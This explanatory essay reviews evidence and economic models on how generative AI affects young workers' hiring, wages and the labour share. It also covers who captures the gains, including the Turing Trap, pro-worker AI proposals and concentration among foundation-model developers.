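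Nobody can tell which firms in ADP's anonymous records use AI, but researchers can do so with Danish data. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to government employment records up to December 2024. They too found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce their employment of young people more than other workplaces did.

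This is the best evidence against AI as the main cause, at least through the end of 2024. But employers may hold back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they have adopted it, and the records stop before today's AI agents were available. The US data offer weak evidence for the opposite view, since young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most.

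Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in more exposed US occupations. Workers nonetheless estimated, on average, a 20% chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The layoff finding matches the ADP results. A fall in postings would be hard to detect if it affected only beginners.

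In their March report for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory likewise found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They used a national survey in which a relative increase of about one percentage point would have been visible. But they found that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, a result they describe as barely significant. They found no such decline for older workers.

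The weak hiring of young people into exposed jobs is probably real, since it appears in payrolls, a household survey and Danish records. How much of it is due to AI is much less certain. AI is likely part of the cause, because the gap has continued to widen and is linked to the use of AI to automate work. But the education adjustment and the Danish comparison are good reasons not to attribute the whole 19% to AI.

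### Wages, and why helping novices may not get them hired

AI could change pay gaps between occupations or within them. In Anthropic's data, exposed workers earn 47% more than workers whose tasks hardly appear in its logs. That gap between occupations would narrow if AI reduced demand for exposed workers and widen if it made them more valuable.

In the ADP records, base pay has so far followed much the same path in more and less exposed jobs. Real pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed with one employer if their job was exposed, but starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect of chatbot use on earnings of more than 2%. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation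 than for other workers, but there were too few of these users to move the average, and people often change jobs for better pay.

Wages may be slow to adjust. They may also be under both upward and downward pressure, a possibility that Brynjolfsson and colleagues take from work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. When a technology takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people are qualified for what remains, and their pay can rise even as employment falls. Pay tends to fall if the technology takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do the job.

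The customer-support study gives reason to expect smaller pay gaps within occupations, because the assistant helped novices most. That is compatible with the ADP records, which show fewer young workers in customer support and other fields.

Suppose a support center has to resolve 50 issues an hour. Ten veterans resolve three each and ten novices resolve two each. An assistant then raises the novices' output by 30%, to 2.6, and does nothing for the veterans. Eight novices can now handle the 20 issues that used to take ten. The center can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing the next two novices who leave. The remaining novices are closer to the veterans in output, but the center hires fewer beginners.

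The same assistant also gives the center a reason to hire more novices. If a novice earns $20 an hour and a veteran $27, resolving an issue used to cost $10 with a novice and $9 with a veteran. With the assistant, the novice's cost falls to $7.69, so the center could save money by replacing departing veterans with beginners. That would work only if beginners could handle the harder cases, and it would stop making sense if the center bought a system that resolved the simple cases without human help. In the ADP data, employment of experienced workers has held steady while young hires have fallen, so the first effect seems to be stronger in exposed jobs, whatever the cause.

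Wage data are a poor guide to this kind of loss because they cover only people who have jobs. A graduate who can't find a first job has no wage, so pay gaps within an occupation can shrink while incomes among young people become more unequal. Graduates who do find jobs may be doing well. Frank and colleagues found that among graduates whose first jobs were highly exposed, those whose courses had covered more of the work language models can do earned more, though the salaries are estimates from online profiles. If firms keep training fewer beginners, experienced workers will eventually become scarcer, and their pay advantage could grow again.

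## Who owns the models and who receives the gains

Payroll records show workers' earnings but not the income of AI's owners. The Stanford chapter warned that a few large companies might own the best models and gain much of the income and decision-making power. It cited Brynjolfsson's essay on what he calls the Turing Trap to explain why this concentration might be hard to reverse.

### The Turing Trap

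In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person when answering questions. Brynjolfsson thinks AI researchers have made too much of imitation as a goal. If they build machines that do what people already do, he expects the following:

1. Employers have an alternative to hiring a person, so workers can't insist on as much pay.
2. Knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads passes into software. Nobody can buy what a person knows and take it away, but a company can own software, copy it and sell it.
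3. Income and the power to make decisions shift to the software's owners.
4. The owners turn their wealth into political influence. People whom the economy no longer needs have little left to bargain with when they ask for a share.

The last step makes it a trap because, even if a government taxed the owners and distributed the money widely, the recipients would depend on the owners' continued consent. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed that its winners compensate its losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had gained power.

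Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value than augmenting workers. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. He says people still favor automation because it is convenient. Researchers know a task is possible if a person can do it, and managers can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business. US tax law also favors automation. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and firms with employees also pay payroll taxes. Brynjolfsson would end that difference or even tax wages less. He would also subsidize training, which firms neglect because the workers they train can leave for a competitor.

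There is some evidence for the early steps. The customer-support assistant learned from good agents' conversations, and the company could then offer their methods to every novice. Young workers' employment has also grown more slowly in occupations where people use AI to automate work. The essay supports the political step with little more than a historical analogy. The argument also depends on only a few companies owning the technology. If many sellers offered the same replacement for a worker, the worker would still lose bargaining power, but competition would pass much of the gain to customers.

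### When automation helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can create an opportunity for someone else. London taxi drivers must memorize the city's streets, which usually takes three or four years. Phones now provide the same knowledge for free, so almost anyone with a car can drive for Uber or Lyft. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but far more people could do the work.

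Their model can be reduced to an example with three drivers. One knows the streets and produces $100 of rides a day. The other two don't, and earn $80 a day in other jobs. A navigation tool frees all three to spend their time driving, and each now produces $150 of rides. If the tool costs $30 a day and employers compete for drivers, each driver can earn $120. The expert no longer earns more than the others, but all three are better off. (London's taxi drivers lost pay because the newcomers also competed for their passengers, which the example leaves out.)

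The outcome depends on what the tool costs. A seller with no competitors could charge almost $70 a day, which would leave the two newcomers earning barely more than in their old jobs and give the seller nearly the whole gain. Agrawal and colleagues take the cost of AI as given, so their model doesn't resolve the concern about ownership raised in the chapter. In their model, if every available worker is already an expert, there are no newcomers to benefit and wages can fall. Even the threat of automation can lower experts' pay if it strengthens the employer's position in negotiations.

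### Proposals for pro-worker AI

Three MIT economists want governments to influence the kinds of AI that companies build. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it raises the value of human expertise by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five types, only one of which clearly qualifies.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor share |
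|---|---|---|---|
| Helps workers with existing tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Improves existing machines | Faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Automates tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
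| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Expertise has to be scarce to be valuable. US air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both direct traffic safely, but controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost any adult can learn the crossing guard's job in a few days. A tool that helps novices perform like experts, as the customer-support assistant did, makes expertise less scarce.

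Gans, one of the economists behind the taxi example, criticizes this scheme in *wtf is pro worker ai*. He sees a contradiction in asking a technology to expand workers' abilities while keeping those abilities rare enough to stay valuable. Education also makes expertise more common, he argues, yet nobody calls universal schooling bad for workers. This is a good objection to the definition, but whether newcomers gain more than experts lose has to be measured case by case.

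Gans also complains that the proposed policies don't follow from any clear market failure. This is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues do describe one. When workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, their employer has a reason to automate their jobs even if that is wasteful. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could get only $25 in another job. A machine that costs $30 an hour saves the firm $10, but the economy spends $30 to free labor worth $25. This market failure supports their proposal to tax hiring and equipment more equally, but it does little to justify some of their other eight proposals, such as looser occupational licensing.

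Government purchasing may be the most practical of the nine. Public insurance pays for 43% of US health spending, so the government could reward tools that help nurses and other staff take on more demanding work. The list also includes stricter antitrust enforcement, because start-ups tend to build what the dominant AI companies will buy.

### Why a few companies might dominate

Training a model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, conclude that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. The Stanford chapter cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. For GPT-4 the estimate was more than $100 million. A company's average cost is

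cost per answer = training cost / number of answers + cost of running the model once.

Suppose training costs $100 million and running the model costs a tenth of a cent per answer. A company that sells a billion answers has an average cost of 10.1 cents, and one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 0.2 cents. A newcomer would need a huge number of customers to match the larger company's price.

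Scarce inputs make entry harder still. Large technology companies hold much of the private data, a few firms dominate the design and manufacture of chips, and not many engineers can build a leading model. The breadth of foundation models also favors large developers, since one model can both plan holidays and find errors in code. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, where these barriers are lower.

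They worried most that leading developers would extend their power into the products that other firms build on the models. But they also saw advantages in concentration. A single producer doesn't pay twice for similar training runs and, with no rivals, may be under less pressure to release a model before it is safe. They therefore suggested regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and access.

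### Control, suppliers and prices in 2026

Frontier model development is concentrated, but no single company has a monopoly. Carollo and colleagues name five dominant US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. One reason none has a monopoly may be that a leader has to pay to train a new model every few months, and each new generation gives rivals a chance to overtake it.

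Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are used less than their capabilities would suggest. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models, but in a March 2026 poll cited by Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models. A similarly small share of businesses used the platforms associated with them, though that share had risen modestly since the start of the year. Open models have gained much more share on services such as OpenRouter, which let developers send requests to many models. Customers of these services use AI heavily and know it well, so others may also move to open models.

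The chapter was right that private models would stay ahead, but their lead of months is smaller than the large gap it expected. It was also too hopeful about grassroots projects. Much of the competition has come from well-funded companies, including Meta, which began releasing its Llama models in 2023. Vipra and Korinek saw releasing models as a strategy for a company that had not been first to the market. A company can stop publishing its models, so people who rely on them still depend on that company for the next version.

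Counting models can also make the market look more competitive than it is. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, notes that rival models may all depend on the same chips, cloud provider or distribution platform. Nvidia, for example, has a strategic position in advanced AI chips and the software used with them.

Some of the gains may therefore go to suppliers instead of model developers. Developers' revenues have grown rapidly, according to Carollo and colleagues, but they also pay for computing capacity, which they build themselves or get from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Demand from data centers has pushed up the price of memory chips. Rising revenues and prices don't show who makes the most profit. The Stanford chapter treated computing power as a barrier to entry and didn't consider how much its suppliers might earn.

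Users can still benefit from falling costs. If better algorithms keep making models three times more efficient every year, as in the estimate that Carollo and colleagues cite, work that costs a dollar today will cost about 11 cents in two years. Competition determines how much of that saving reaches users.

Prices can be low even if only a few companies own the models. A company may be the only one offering a new capability for a few months before its rivals catch up. Once an open-weight model can do the same thing, anyone with suitable chips can sell the service for little more than it costs to run.

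Even when models get cheaper, customers may end up paying more if they always buy the newest model or give it longer tasks. US software prices have gone up, and Carollo and colleagues think added AI features may be part of the reason.

Even when access is cheap, a model's owner decides who may use it and for what. As Marciniak points out, a customer that has fitted its data, procedures and staff training to one supplier may find it expensive to leave.

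### Workers and owners of capital

Workers as a group could receive a smaller share of income even if AI companies compete fiercely. In the scenario model by Korinek and colleagues, when AI takes over a task, the money that used to pay a worker goes to capital (machines, software and computing power), even if automating the task saves little. Firms then want more capital, and while it is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. In the long run firms can build as much capital as they need, and the productivity gain goes to workers as higher wages.

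In simplified form,

wage gain ≈ share of work done with AI × saving on that work − ⅔ × rise in the price of using capital.

The ⅔ is capital's 40% share of income divided by labor's 60%. In the substantial scenario, at the start of 2030, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it for 40% of that work, or 12% of the total. The saving is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36% of costs. If capital were unlimited, wages would be about 5.5% higher than without AI. But capital becomes 4.6% more expensive to use, which reduces the gain to about 2.4% by the formula. The exact solution is 1.9%. Wages could even fall if AI saved little on each task and capital were scarce enough.

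Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the resulting GDP and labor share for 2030. Workers' income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, and the rest of GDP goes to capital. Amounts are in trillions of 2025 dollars.

| Scenario | GDP | Labor share | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33.5 | 60% | 20.1 | 13.4 |
| Modest | 34.1 | 59.4% | 20.3 | 13.8 |
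| Substantial | 36.3 | 56.1% | 20.4 | 15.9 |
| Extreme | 44.4 | 45.2% | 20.1 | 24.3 |

Owners of capital receive about nine-tenths of the extra output in the substantial scenario and all of it in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and nearly one in five people in this group is unemployed. Pay in all other jobs is 34% higher than it would be without AI.

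Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The publisher, Anthropic, is an AI developer. The model leaves out policy responses, recessions, financial crises, catastrophic risks and rapid progress in robotics. In the model, job losses don't reduce consumer spending, and displaced workers who find a job in another field immediately earn that field's full wage, which understates their losses. Some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects that are already visible.

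The model's most important simplification for the question of ownership is that markets are competitive and there is only one kind of capital. It therefore can't represent the extra profits of a company with few competitors, or how chipmakers, AI developers and other owners divide the gain. Some of those owners are workers who hold shares through their pensions.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, by three economists outside the AI industry (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), also includes a 30-year scenario in which all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the income distribution. In another scenario, everyone gains in proportion to their existing income. The economists assume these outcomes to study the federal budget. They too give no probabilities, so the paper doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

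The measured labor share was falling long before generative AI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a decline in the United States and many other countries over the past two decades. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that AI was responsible. The modest scenario's drop of 0.6 points by 2030 would be hard to distinguish from the earlier trend, though the substantial scenario's drop of 3.9 points would be much easier. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's data can't show which one the economy is following.
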